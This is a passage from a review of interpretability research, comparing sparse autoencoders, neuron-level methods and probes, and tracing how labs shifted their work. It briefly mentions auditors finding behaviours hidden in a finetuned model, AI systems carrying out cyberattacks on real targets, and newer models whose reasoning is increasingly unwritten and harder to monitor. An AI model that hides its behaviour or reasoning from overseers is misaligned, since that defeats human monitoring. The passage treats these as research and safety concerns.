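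In a follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether this is useful for safety. They found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a finetuned model. As detectors, neurons have the same weakness as SAE latents when labels are available, but they need no extra training.

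Shone worked through Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the idea has support at a second company. It is too early to say that neurons will replace SAEs. Neurons are the units of the MLPs, but most of the SAEs discussed here decompose the residual stream, which has no units of its own that anyone expects to be interpretable.

### Monitoring models in use

Classifiers that need little computation have prevailed over SAEs for detecting known dangers in deployed models. Google DeepMind's research on cyberattacks showed that the company used what it had learned about probes to deploy them for Gemini. *Monitoring concepts*, a list of research in this area, includes a project that reuses the model's own representations to reduce the computation needed for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for dangerous help. Hoagy Cunningham, the project's first author, also led one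 of the two 2023 papers that brought SAEs to language models.

The roles of SAEs and probes sometimes overlap. After an investigation turns up an SAE latent, Anthropic sometimes uses it as a probe, monitoring for the concept with a simple check on one direction.

### What changed because of the posts?

Most signs of a shift in investment are choices by particular people and teams, which are weaker evidence than a count of papers or staff over time, but they point the same way. Neuronpedia, which displays SAE latents, now also hosts demonstrations of NLAs and the improved Jacobian lens. Lisa Dunlap, who co-wrote the SAE toolkit with Nanda and Smith, was working on neurons a year later. McGrath, who had defended SAEs against Google DeepMind in 2025, co-wrote Goodfire's argument for studying neurons directly.

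Investors and large companies have shown interest in the newer approach. In late 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But SAE research has continued. Google DeepMind released its largest set of SAEs nine months after saying it would deprioritise them, and Anthropic was still trying new designs in mid-2026.

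The March 2025 post clearly changed what Google DeepMind's own team did, and the team later broadened the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The post also plausibly shaped the argument for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, since Peng and colleagues were responding to it directly. But it shares the credit with *AxBench* and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which supplied most of the negative evidence that Peng and colleagues discussed.

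Other changes have separate causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues criticised SAEs for their fixed vocabulary, gaps in coverage and the work needed to interpret latents, all problems researchers knew from using them. NLAs also depend on language models good enough to write and read detailed descriptions. Goodfire bases its case on doubts about superposition, newer models and AI agents that can run thousands of experiments on neurons, none of which came from the harmful-intent experiment.

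Anthropic's interpretability team made a change similar to Google DeepMind's, but explained it differently. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but had moved over the past year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was the growing number of incidents that need investigating, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. Another was that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which Claude Mythos 5.2 does much better than earlier Claude models. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Both are reasons to look inside models now, whether or not SAEs are the best tool.
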